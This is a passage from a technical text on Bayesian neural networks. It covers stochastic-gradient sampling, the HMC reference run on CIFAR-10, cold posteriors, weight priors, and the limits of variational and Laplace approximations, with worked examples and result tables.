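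HMC is also expensive, since every leapfrog step needs a gradient over the whole training set. Stochastic-gradient samplers use a small random batch instead and skip the accept-or-reject step. The basic one, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is ordinary training with added noise:

$$w \leftarrow w - h\,\nabla U(w) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(0, I).$$

Skipping the correction introduces a bias. In the running example with $h = 0.1$, the list has variance 0.556 instead of 0.5 even with exact gradients, and batch noise adds to the error.

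### The 2021 reference run

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied full HMC to networks of a realistic design. Their main model was a 20-layer residual network with about 270,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They also sampled a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They used no data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

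The sampling takes so much computation because each trajectory is long. A weight acted on only by a prior with standard deviation $\sigma$ would oscillate with period $2\pi\sigma$. After a quarter period, its position would depend only on the random momentum, so the new sample would be independent of the old one. With a prior variance of 1/5 and steps of 0.00001, a quarter period takes about 70,000 leapfrog steps, each requiring a pass through all 50,000 images. Three chains of 240 samples therefore needed around 50 million passes, while ordinary training of such a network takes a few hundred.

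On ordinary test data, the sampled networks beat standard training and deep ensembles in accuracy and in log-likelihood, a score that penalises confident mistakes. The researchers then used the HMC samples as a reference posterior to judge methods that need less compute. In the table, agreement is the share of CIFAR-10 test images for which a method and the reference give the same class the highest probability. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so lower is better. The top row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

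| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One network, standard training | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| The same, cyclical step sizes | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
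| The same, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 |

Deep ensembles are closer to the reference than mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, even though only the latter has a Bayesian derivation. The ensembles are about as close as SGLD, which was designed to sample the posterior.

Some of this agreement follows from accuracy alone, because two classifiers agree whenever both are right. If HMC and the ensemble made their errors independently, they would still agree on about 79% of images. The other 12 points come from shared errors, which may partly reflect hard images. The table also compares predictions one image at a time, so it can't show whether a method gets joint predictions right.

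### Did the chains cover the posterior?

The sampler may have missed most of the posterior, which would make this run a poor reference. The first evidence in the run's favour comes from $\hat{R}$, a diagnostic that compares the variance of all chains pooled together with the average variance inside each chain. If two chains each have variance 1 but centre on 0 and 1, the pooled variance is 1.25, and a ratio that far above 1 is a warning that the chains are exploring different places. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found $\hat{R}$ below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. For the weights, most values were also small, but some were very large. A sceptic can argue that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so a function that many weight settings implement should get more probability than one that few implement. Chains that move quickly between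 basins of low loss might overcount the narrow ones, which tend to generalise badly, and that would explain why the sampled networks did worse than ordinary training.

The last step of that argument needs correcting, because the sampled networks did better than standard training on ordinary test images, by six percentage points, and did worse only on corrupted images. Bayes' rule also doesn't guarantee the best predictions on corrupted images when the prior or likelihood is wrong.

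Poor mixing in weight space is also weaker evidence than it looks. A layer with 16 hidden units has about 20 trillion reorderings that leave the network's function unchanged, so a chain that stays within one of them loses no information about the predictions. If a wide basin holds 90% of the probability and a narrow one holds 10%, a correct sampler in the narrow basin is nine times as likely to leave at any moment as one in the wide basin. Frequent crossings therefore bring each basin's share of the samples closer to its probability. When chains rarely cross, those shares instead reflect where the chains started.

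*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022), by Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, gives direct evidence of that trouble from the released samples. All three chains predicted the same class on 90% of ordinary test images, but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of corruption. To check whether the small number of samples could explain this, they made artificial chains by resampling one real chain, and these agreed on more than 94% of images, whether ordinary or corrupted. So the real chains had settled in different parts of the posterior, and a fourth would probably have found another. The objection is right about unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary test images the run is still a useful reference, as long as readers don't give much weight to differences of a point or two in the table.

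### Why exact averaging can fail on shifted inputs

The poor results on corrupted images come mainly from a cause that would remain under perfect sampling, rather than from incomplete coverage. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) identified this cause in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In the most striking case, heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average got 44% right, while a single trained network got 69% right.

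Their explanation starts with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which some pixels near the border are black in every training image. A black pixel has value zero, so the weights attached to it never affect a training prediction, and the likelihood doesn't depend on them. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the rest, their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random values for them. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them to zero instead. When a test image has noise in these border pixels, the noise doesn't affect the trained network, but the sampled networks multiply it by random weights.

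In a linear model, the random contributions cancel in the average and only widen the predictive distribution, which is arguably the right response to a pixel that was never lit in the training data. But hidden units in modern networks usually apply a function such as $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with 0, so the noise changes the average prediction as well as its spread. Suppose 100 border pixels light up with brightness 0.5 and their weights have prior $N(0,1)$. The extra input to a hidden unit then has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. If the unit has no other input, its average output is about 2, compared with 0 in the trained network.

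The argument covers any direction in which the training inputs never vary, such as a fixed relation between neighbouring pixels. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked this by adding noise to MNIST images along the directions of least and greatest variation in the training data. Noise in the low-variation directions hurt the Bayesian average but barely touched the trained network, while noise in the high-variation directions hurt both about equally. The mechanism also accounts for the robustness of deep ensembles, since every member is a trained network with the irrelevant weights near zero. (The experiments used short single chains on small networks, but the result about unconstrained weights is a theorem.)

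This is a failure of the prior. A person who looks at digits knows that the border carries no information, but under a prior that gives the weights on border pixels the same spread as all the others, the border could matter a great deal. The researchers instead used a prior on the first layer that has little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, though not all. The new prior depends on the training images but not their labels, so it is a mild case of learning the prior from the data.

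### Cold posteriors

A year before the reference run, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported a more general problem. They divided the energy by a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \exp\{-U(w)/T\} = \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives the Bayesian posterior. Lower temperatures concentrate it around its peaks, and at $T = 0$ only the most probable weights remain. In the running example the cold posterior is $N(0.5, 0.5T)$, so $T = 0.1$ cuts the variance from 0.5 to 0.05 without moving the mean. Raising only the likelihood to the tenth power, as some methods do, gives $N(0.91, 0.09)$, which also moves the mean. Researchers often call this second version tempering.

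If the posterior were right, $T = 1$ should predict best on average. Wenzel and colleagues found that it did worse than standard training for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration all improved below about $T = 0.1$, and the gains persisted down to $T = 0.0001$. On IMDB reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They also found undisclosed cold posteriors in earlier papers, one of them caused by a programming mistake.

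They first suspected their sampler. But on artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, where $T = 1$ is optimal by construction, both their stochastic-gradient sampler and HMC did best at $T = 1$. That leaves the prior and the likelihood as possible causes, and researchers have since proposed several specific explanations.

Data augmentation is the best-supported explanation for the CIFAR-10 result. Flipped and cropped copies of an image carry some extra information, but less than new images would, and the usual likelihood has no rule for weighting them. The reference run used no augmentation and showed little sign of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that switching augmentation off also removes the effect with Wenzel and colleagues' sampler. But the IMDB experiment didn't use augmentation,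 so something else must have contributed there.

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes the cold posterior effect to the way data sets are built. Suppose an image enters the data only if $S$ people independently give it the same label. The probability of a label is then proportional to $p(y \mid x, w)^S$, which is the usual likelihood with its logarithm multiplied by $S$. If a single labeller would say "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, three labellers who agree have said "cat" with probability 0.9986. A model that ignores this selection overestimates the noise in the labels, and cooling the posterior partly corrects the error. Noci and colleagues produced a cold posterior effect by curating artificial data this way but didn't find one in a real curated data set.

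A poor prior should matter most when data are scarce, whereas curation should require the same temperature at every sample size. Noci and colleagues tested the two explanations by training on random subsets of the data, and concluded that the prior plays a strong part. They could produce the effect with augmentation, curation or a bad prior alone, so they did not expect one simple fix. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) connects the explanations through underfitting. A misspecified prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the $T = 1$ posterior underfits the training data. We can use this to predict when cooling will help, but not to find which part of the model is misspecified.

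More recent work attributes much of the remaining effect to crude approximations. When *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on the same IMDB task, Gaussian approximations did much better at $T < 1$ than at $T = 1$, while the samplers showed only a very mild effect. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) explains how an approximation that ignores correlations between weights can make predictions too uncertain, even when the exact posterior is Gaussian. A suitable low temperature then recovers the exact predictive distribution, so cooling makes the method's predictions more Bayesian.

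Reinforcement learning is an exception. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that Bayesian agents in a suite of simplified Atari games performed better as the temperature fell, even though such agents start with little data and are supposed to need their uncertainty to explore. As of 2026, careful sampling on clean data shows little need for cooling in standard image and text classification, but a low optimal temperature elsewhere is a sign that the prior, the likelihood or the approximation is wrong. Tuning the temperature can improve predictions without revealing which. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) proposes choosing it by maximising a likelihood, which takes less computation than sampling at many temperatures. Choosing the temperature is the same problem as weighting the loss in generalised Bayesian inference, and a temperature chosen on the data is no longer fixed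 in advance.

### Do weight priors express a belief?

Behind the disputes about temperature is a more basic one about whether the usual prior on weights deserves updating at all. Carles Gelada and Jacob Buckman made the sceptical case in early 2020. Consider two networks that both fit the training data perfectly, one of which predicts new cases well and the other badly. Their likelihoods are equal, so

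$$\frac{p(w_{\text{good}} \mid D)}{p(w_{\text{bad}} \mid D)} = \frac{p(w_{\text{good}})}{p(w_{\text{bad}})}.$$

The result then depends on the prior. Nobody had shown that the usual independent normal priors favour networks that generalise. If they don't, the Bayesian average gives bad networks as much weight as good ones, and computing it more accurately won't help.

Wilson and Izmailov defend the other side. They concede that nobody has opinions about individual weights, but argue that a prior on weights combined with an architecture implies a prior on functions, and that much of the prior belief comes from the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same filter across the whole image, so even with random weights it treats a shape in one corner much like the same shape in another.

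Wenzel and colleagues drew random weights for their residual network from such a prior and found that a typical draw assigns nearly all training images to the same few classes. This does not match anyone's beliefs about photographs. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. However, the reference run gave similar results for several prior variances, and for normal, logistic and mixture priors. It also beat standard training on ordinary test images, which would be hard to explain if the prior weighted good and bad networks equally.

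The evidence suggests that how much the prior matters depends on the input. Near the training data, the architecture and the data mostly determine the predictions, and the exact prior on weights matters little. In directions along which the data never vary, the posterior is the same as the prior, so Gelada and Buckman's complaint applies in full. This is a problem for safety uses, which rely on the uncertainty estimate mostly for unfamiliar inputs.

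### The 2026 case for routine sampling

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling is now practical outside research, although the reference run suggested that it took too much compute for ordinary use. In recent methods, each chain starts from a network that ordinary training has already optimised. They report that sampling then takes about as long as the training did, where it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. This "parity" means that sampling roughly doubles the total computing time for each chain.

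In their own timing experiment, a network with three hidden layers of 16 units and fewer than 700 weights predicts the noise of aircraft wing sections. One chain of 1,000 samples gave the test data a higher log-likelihood than a deep ensemble of 10 networks. An ensemble needed 35 members to match it and took longer, even on 10 processor cores in parallel. For larger networks, they collect results from other experiments.

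| Network and task | Sampled weights | Baseline | Baseline result | Sampling result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | Log-likelihood −0.30, accuracy 90% | −0.26, 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | Log-likelihood −0.99, accuracy 77% | −0.77, 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Averaged training weights | Log-likelihood −0.56, calibration error 0.014 | −0.31, 0.005 |
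| Llama 3, detecting unfamiliar text | 218 million of 8 billion | One trained network | Detection score 0.80, loss on English 4.20 | 0.95, 4.40 |

The ResNet-18 and vision transformer rows are the most informative, because they compare sampling with an ensemble. For ResNet-18, sampling's log-likelihood of −0.26 means that the typical probability given to the correct label is $e^{-0.26} = 0.77$, a modest gain over the ensemble's 0.74. For the vision transformer the gain is larger, from 0.37 to 0.46. In the Llama 3 experiment, by Duffield and colleagues, sampling was much better at distinguishing unfamiliar from familiar text but slightly worse at predicting English. The baseline was a single network, so the result doesn't show that sampling beats an ensemble.

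Sampling also adds computation after training, because each prediction needs one pass through every stored network. Sommer and Rügamer calculate that recent sampled networks can be up to 1,000 times as computationally demanding to run as an ordinary network, even with parallel processing. They propose compressing the samples afterwards, and regard this as the main unsolved problem. The computation needed for prediction would probably determine whether an engineer could use sampling to monitor a deployed system in real time.

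None of these experiments measures distance from a reference posterior. Better test scores are good evidence that sampling is useful, but weaker evidence that it is close to the exact answer. There is also reason to doubt that it is close, because chains that start from trained networks mostly explore near their starting points. Suppose training ends in each of two basins half the time, but the posterior puts 90% of its probability in the first. If networks in the first basin give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and those in the second give it 0.1, the exact prediction is 0.82. Chains that never cross between the basins will together give 0.5, however many samples each one draws. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence in networks of this size, and they consider the standard checks inadequate: $\hat{R}$ on weights is uninformative for the reasons already given, and checking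 that chains make similar predictions can penalise them for exploring different regions. They claim that flexible local sampling approximates the posterior better than a rigid Gaussian does. The results support this for predictions on test data, at the network sizes tried so far.

For the largest models, they suggest sampling only some of the weights and keeping the rest at their trained values. Sharma and colleagues had already found, across eight data sets and four kinds of inference, that this can work as well as or better than treating every weight as uncertain. Such a sampler targets the posterior of a smaller model, in which most of the network is fixed and known. Its predictions therefore omit any uncertainty about the fixed weights, however long the chain runs.

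## Variational and Laplace approximations

Variational inference and the Laplace approximation both start from a stated prior and likelihood and replace the exact posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a normal one. Few methods for large networks have a clearer Bayesian derivation. But the derivation doesn't fully determine the predictions, which also depend on what the chosen family of distributions can represent and which member of it the method picks.

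### The variational objective

Variational inference looks for the distribution $q(w)$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior. As shown earlier, this is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w)),$$

the expected log-likelihood minus the divergence from the prior. (To derive this, write the divergence from the posterior as the average of $\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)$ over weights drawn from $q$, and replace $p(w \mid D)$ using Bayes' rule.) The first term is high when typical draws from $q$ fit the data, and the second penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior or becoming much narrower than it. The objective equals $\log p(D)$, the log evidence, minus the divergence from the posterior. Since that divergence is never negative, researchers call the objective the evidence lower bound or ELBO.

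In the running example (prior $N(0,1)$, noise variance 1, one reading of 1), let $q$ be $N(m, s^2)$. Apart from a constant, the objective is

$$-\tfrac12\left[(1-m)^2 + s^2\right] - \tfrac12\left[m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right].$$

The objective is highest at $m = 0.5$ and $s^2 = 0.5$, where $q$ is the exact posterior. With the constant included, its value there is −1.52, which equals $\log p(D)$. If $q$ must have a standard deviation of 0.001, the highest possible value is −7.58, and the shortfall of 6.06 nats is the KL divergence of $q$ from the posterior.

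Nobody can compute the expectation exactly for a neural network, so software draws random weights $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution. It then computes the loss for that draw and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by gradient descent.

### Independent weights

A normal distribution that includes every correlation between weights is too large to store. For the 270,000-weight network of the 2021 reference run, the covariance matrix has about 36 billion distinct entries. Under the mean-field assumption, the weights are independent, so each needs only a mean and a variance.

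To see what assuming independence loses, suppose two weights have independent $N(0,1)$ priors, and each reading measures their sum, but not their difference, with noise variance 1. After nine readings the posterior is a long, thin ridge along which one weight rises as the other falls. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, which is the variance it would have if the other weight were known. A wider independent distribution would put much of its probability off the ridge, where the posterior has almost none, and the KL divergence penalises that heavily.

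| Variance of | Exact, 9 readings | Mean-field, 9 readings | Exact, 99 readings | Mean-field, 99 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0.526 | 0.1 | 0.503 | 0.01 |
| The sum | 0.105 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| The difference | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 |

Mean-field inference overstates the uncertainty about the sum, which the data measure, by a factor of about two. It is ten times too confident about the difference after nine readings and a hundred times too confident after ninety-nine, although none of the readings carried any information about the difference. Epistemic uncertainty should not shrink in response to irrelevant data.

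### Uncertainty between two clusters

Variational methods can have a similar problem when there is a gap in the training data. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) proved that for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, there are simple cases where two popular variational families can't be confident at two clusters of data and uncertain in between.

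The first family is mean-field normal distributions. They limit the output variance on any line segment that passes through the origin, or that crosses at a right angle a plane where one input coordinate is zero. At any point on the segment that is closer to the origin (or the plane) than both ends are, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. If there is a cluster of data at each end and the variance at each is 0.01, the variance at these points can't exceed 0.02, however far apart the clusters are.

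The theorem for dropout is stricter. If dropout applies only to hidden units, the variance is a convex function of the input, so between any two points it never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. These bounds come from the approximating families alone, so a better optimiser or a different prior can't remove them.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows why correlation matters:

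$$f(x) = b + w_1 \max(0, x) + w_2 \max(0, -x),$$

with data at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. If $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent, the variance is $V[b] + V[w_1]$ at $x = 1$ and $V[b]$ at $x = 0$. A network that is sure of its output at the data must then be at least as sure in the middle. But suppose the weights are correlated so that $w_1 = w_2 = -b$. The function becomes $b(1 - |x|)$, which has no variance at the data and variance $V[b]$ halfway between. The general proof for dropout uses the same idea. Given the first layer, the output variance is a sum of squared hidden activations with positive coefficients, plus a constant. Each squared activation is convex, so the sum is too, and only correlations between output weights could add the negative terms needed for a bump. For mean-field distributions the first layer is random as well, and the proof needs an extra bound on the variance this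 adds.

On a regression problem with two clusters of data, exact inference is much less certain between the clusters than at them. Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with 50 hidden units and computed the exact posterior for an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions with a closed-form posterior for regression). The two results agreed almost perfectly. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them.

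### What changes with depth

The theorems don't apply to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that, for these networks, both families contain distributions whose mean and variance are arbitrarily close to any continuous functions of the input on a bounded region. In their construction for mean-field distributions, nearly all the weights have variance close to zero. One unit in the second hidden layer computes the desired mean, and another computes the desired standard deviation, which the network multiplies by an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

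The result covers only the mean and variance at single inputs, so it doesn't establish that joint predictions are correct. Dropout that also drops inputs is an exception at every depth, because its variance can't be small at two points where its mean predictions are very different. A good distribution in the family is also useful only if maximising the objective finds it.

The experiments compared networks of one to ten hidden layers with the infinitely wide network, along the line joining the two clusters. Both approximations often underestimated the standard deviation in the gap by a factor of ten and somewhat overestimated it at the data. Adding layers did not help. When optimisation started from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, it removed that uncertainty, so the objective itself must be partly responsible. A likely reason is the objective's penalty on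 narrow distributions. Relative to an $N(0,1)$ prior, a weight with a standard deviation of 0.001 adds about 6.4 nats to the penalty, so a thousand such weights add about 6,400.

They then tested the practical consequences on a naval propulsion data set with 14 inputs. Each method started with five labelled examples and requested 50 more labels, one at a time, each for the example whose prediction had the highest variance. The table gives the test error; always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

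| Method and choice of examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network, by variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Infinitely wide network, at random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, by variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, at random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, by variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, at random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

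With one hidden layer, choosing examples by mean-field uncertainty was far worse than choosing at random. It chose no examples from some clusters near the centre of the data, where the theorem restricts its variance. With four layers, it was about as good as random choice, while exact inference cut the error by a factor of three.

The evidence about deep networks is weaker than the theorems about shallow ones. A NeurIPS reviewer who recommended acceptance suspected that the effects are much stronger with few examples and few inputs, and that the deeper networks needed their own training settings. Another reviewer considered mean-field overconfidence textbook knowledge. Textbooks do describe the overconfidence, but they don't show that a neural network will have it whatever its means and variances are.

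### The case for depth

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that correlations between weights matter less in deep networks because depth creates them anyway. Suppose the two weights in the table above are products, $w_1 = ab$ and $w_2 = ac$, with $a$ uncertain, $b$ close to 1 and $c$ close to −1. The three factors are independent, yet the sum of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is nearly certain while their difference varies widely, as in the exact posterior.

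"Liberty or Depth" (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) proves that in a network without nonlinear units, three layers of independent weights can produce correlations between every pair of entries in the product of the weight matrices. It extends this result locally to some nonlinear networks, and shows that with two sufficiently wide hidden layers, independent weights can reproduce essentially any posterior predictive distribution for a single input. The required weights may score badly on the variational objective, however, so the proof doesn't show that variational inference will find them.

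Their experiments are more favourable to leaving out correlations between weights than those of Foong and colleagues. On a small classification problem, they drew Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from networks with about 1,000 weights and fitted two normal distributions to one peak of the posterior, one with correlations and one without. Leaving out correlations made the approximation much worse in shallow networks, but the difference shrank quickly with depth. They also collected results on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where methods with and without correlations had similar accuracy but differed more in calibration. For two large networks under the same method, leaving out correlations roughly doubled the calibration error, from 0.020 to 0.046 and from 0.028 to 0.057.

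Both groups agree that deep mean-field families contain good approximations, but they disagree about whether training finds them. They also measured different things. Farquhar and colleagues compared distributions over weights and test scores on familiar images, whereas Foong and colleagues compared predictions with exact inference in regions without data. Good ImageNet scores are a reason to use mean-field inference for classifying ordinary photographs, but little reason to trust its uncertainty in regions without data. Even on ordinary test images, mean-field inference was further from the sampled posterior than a deep ensemble was in the reference run.

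### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that ordinary training has already produced. At the trained weights $\hat w$, the energy $U(w)$ defined earlier has zero gradient, so near them

$$U(w) \approx U(\hat w) + \tfrac12 (w - \hat w)^\top H (w - \hat w),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-U(w)}$, and exponentiating a quadratic gives a normal distribution, $N(\hat w, H^{-1})$. Directions in which the loss rises steeply get a small variance, and flat directions get a large one. In the running example the second derivative of the energy is 2, so the variance is 0.5, which is exact. For the pair of weights measured through their sum, the full matrix $H$ also reproduces the exact posterior, including the ridge.

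In a network, $H$ is expensive, and at imperfectly trained weights it may not correspond to a normal distribution at all. Most implementations replace it with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix,

$$G = \sum_n J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n + \alpha I,$$

where $J_n$ records how the output for training example $n$ changes with each weight, $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to that output, and $\alpha$ is the precision of the prior. This matrix is still too large for big networks, so implementations often keep only correlations within each layer, in compressed form.

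Sampling a network's weights from the Laplace approximation can give terrible predictions. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*. The trained network classified 80.9% of test images correctly, but averaging over networks sampled from the approximation gave only 21.7%. Its average log-likelihood was −2.11, barely better than the −2.30 from giving each of the ten classes equal probability.

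The smallest network with this problem multiplies its input by two weights, $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$. Suppose both weights have the prior $N(0,1)$ and the training data are ninety-nine readings of 1 at $x = 1$, with noise variance 1. Training ends with both weights at about 0.995, so the network predicts 0.99. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount $t$ leaves the prediction unchanged to first order, so the data contribute nothing to $G$ in that direction and the variance there is the prior variance of 1. But the exact prediction falls from 0.99 to $0.99 - t^2$, and $t^2$ averages 0.5 under the Laplace distribution. The sampled networks therefore predict 0.49 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71, even though every training reading was 1.

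### Why another approximation improves the fit

The remedy is to replace the network at prediction time with its linear approximation in the weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, \hat w) + J(x)(w - \hat w).$$

In the example, the prediction is now 0.99 with a variance of 0.01, matching the answer for a single unknown number. With the same normal distribution over weights as before, Immer and colleagues raised the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.7% to 81.4%. The linearised predictions were also better than the trained network's at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, with a detection score of 0.84 against 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. Their calibration error on ordinary test images was slightly higher, at 0.084 against 0.066. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) recounts that David MacKay linearised the network at prediction time when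 he introduced the method in 1992.

Immer and colleagues explain the improvement by arguing that the Gauss–Newton matrix is the curvature of the linearised model, so the normal distribution is a posterior for that model and predictions should come from it too. They illustrate this with a classifier that has a slope and a shift, trained on data that step up from one class to the other. The true posterior allows only upward slopes, but the symmetric normal distribution also includes some downward ones. The original network turns these into reversed predictions, whereas the linearised network only extends its behaviour near the trained weights.

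*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) traces the failure to the geometry of the weights. In the two-weight network, doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the function unchanged. All the pairs with product 0.99 lie on a curve, and the Laplace distribution spreads along a straight line that touches this curve at one point and then leaves it. Linearising the network straightens the curve, so moving along the line no longer changes the predictions at the training inputs. Large networks have far more weights than there are training outputs, so they have very many such directions, all with the prior's full variance. Consistent with this explanation, Roy and colleagues found less underfitting when they kept the same network and added training data, which leaves fewer such directions.

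They also tested a fix that keeps the original network. It takes many small random steps and recomputes the curvature after each one, so the samples follow the bends. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking a single step. The accuracies below are for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Data | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
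| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

Sampled Laplace looks less bad on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a very narrow prior to get meaningful samples. They note that such a prior also reduces predictive uncertainty to almost nothing, so it hides the underfitting by removing nearly all the uncertainty the method is meant to estimate.

The posterior described earlier is the limiting case of the same geometry, since it varies only along directions that leave the training outputs unchanged. After linearisation, its predictions don't vary on the training inputs, and any variation elsewhere comes from the prior.

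This work makes a strong case that sampled Laplace fails because it applies a distribution derived for a linear model to a nonlinear network. The repaired method predicts with the linear model instead, so it is at best exact for that model, not for the original network. The linear model's features, $J(x)$, depend on the trained weights, and therefore on the labels. The derivation is valid only if those features are taken as given, so it leaves out uncertainty about which features training might have found.

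*Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) avoids the distribution over weights by adding the model's own prediction to the training data and measuring how much the fit changes. For the line $y = \theta x$ after ninety-nine readings at $x = 1$, the precision of the slope is 100. Adding a point at $x = 10$ would double the precision, while adding one at $x = 1$ would raise it to 101. Half the logarithm of the ratio of new to old precision equals the mutual information between the new reading and the slope, which is 0.35 nats at $x = 10$ and 0.005 nats at $x = 1$. In regression tests, the method was better calibrated than the usual Laplace approximation.

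### Last layers and adapters

Treating all layers before the last as fixed takes less computation. These layers turn an input into features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer is a linear model on those features, so no linearisation is needed. With normal noise and a normal prior, the posterior over the last-layer weights has a closed form. The epistemic variance of a prediction is $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of those weights. For a layer with 512 features and one output, $\Sigma$ has only about 131,000 distinct entries, so even a very large network can have an exact last-layer posterior, and some reward models use one. Roy and colleagues suggest that such partial treatments often do well because smaller models have fewer of the troublesome directions.

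Rodemann and colleagues call restricting the posterior to the last layer a different modelling choice rather than a general solution for the whole network. The restriction matters when the learned features are wrong. Suppose that ninety-nine training examples all have a single feature equal to 1, which leaves its weight with a posterior variance of 0.01. If the network also maps an unfamiliar image to a feature of 1, the prediction for that image has an epistemic variance of only 0.01. Another training run might have mapped the image to 5, but the last-layer posterior doesn't include this uncertainty about the feature.

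In language models, engineers can put the distribution on a low-rank adapter instead. Low-rank adaptation freezes a trained weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$, so the layer uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Engineers can fit a variational or Laplace distribution to these entries, though a full covariance matrix for this one correction would still have about two billion distinct entries. As with $w_1 w_2$, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged, so sampling both factors from a normal distribution risks the same underfitting. Linearising the prediction is the natural precaution.

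An adapter posterior treats the frozen weights as known, as does any method that samples only some of a network's weights. If the model learned something false in its original training, every sampled adapter inherits the same error, and the samples may well all agree. The pair of weights measured through their sum shows how much uncertainty this can leave out. If one weight is frozen at its trained value and only the other is inferred from nine readings, the variance of the sum is 0.1, almost exactly the correct 0.105, but the variance of the difference is also 0.1 when it should be 2. A test on held-out data that resemble the training data would measure only the sum, so the partial posterior would pass. Partial posteriors can still help on unfamiliar inputs, as they did in the Llama 3 experiment, which sampled less than 3% of the weights.

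Even a normal distribution over every weight leaves out solutions far from the one it is centred on. The Laplace approximation uses only the curvature at $\hat w$, and the variational objective penalises a distribution that stretches across the improbable region between two separate solutions. In the earlier example of two equally probable regions that disagree about "cat", either method will usually give a probability near 0.9 or 0.1, depending on where training ended, with little epistemic uncertainty.

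## Monte Carlo dropout

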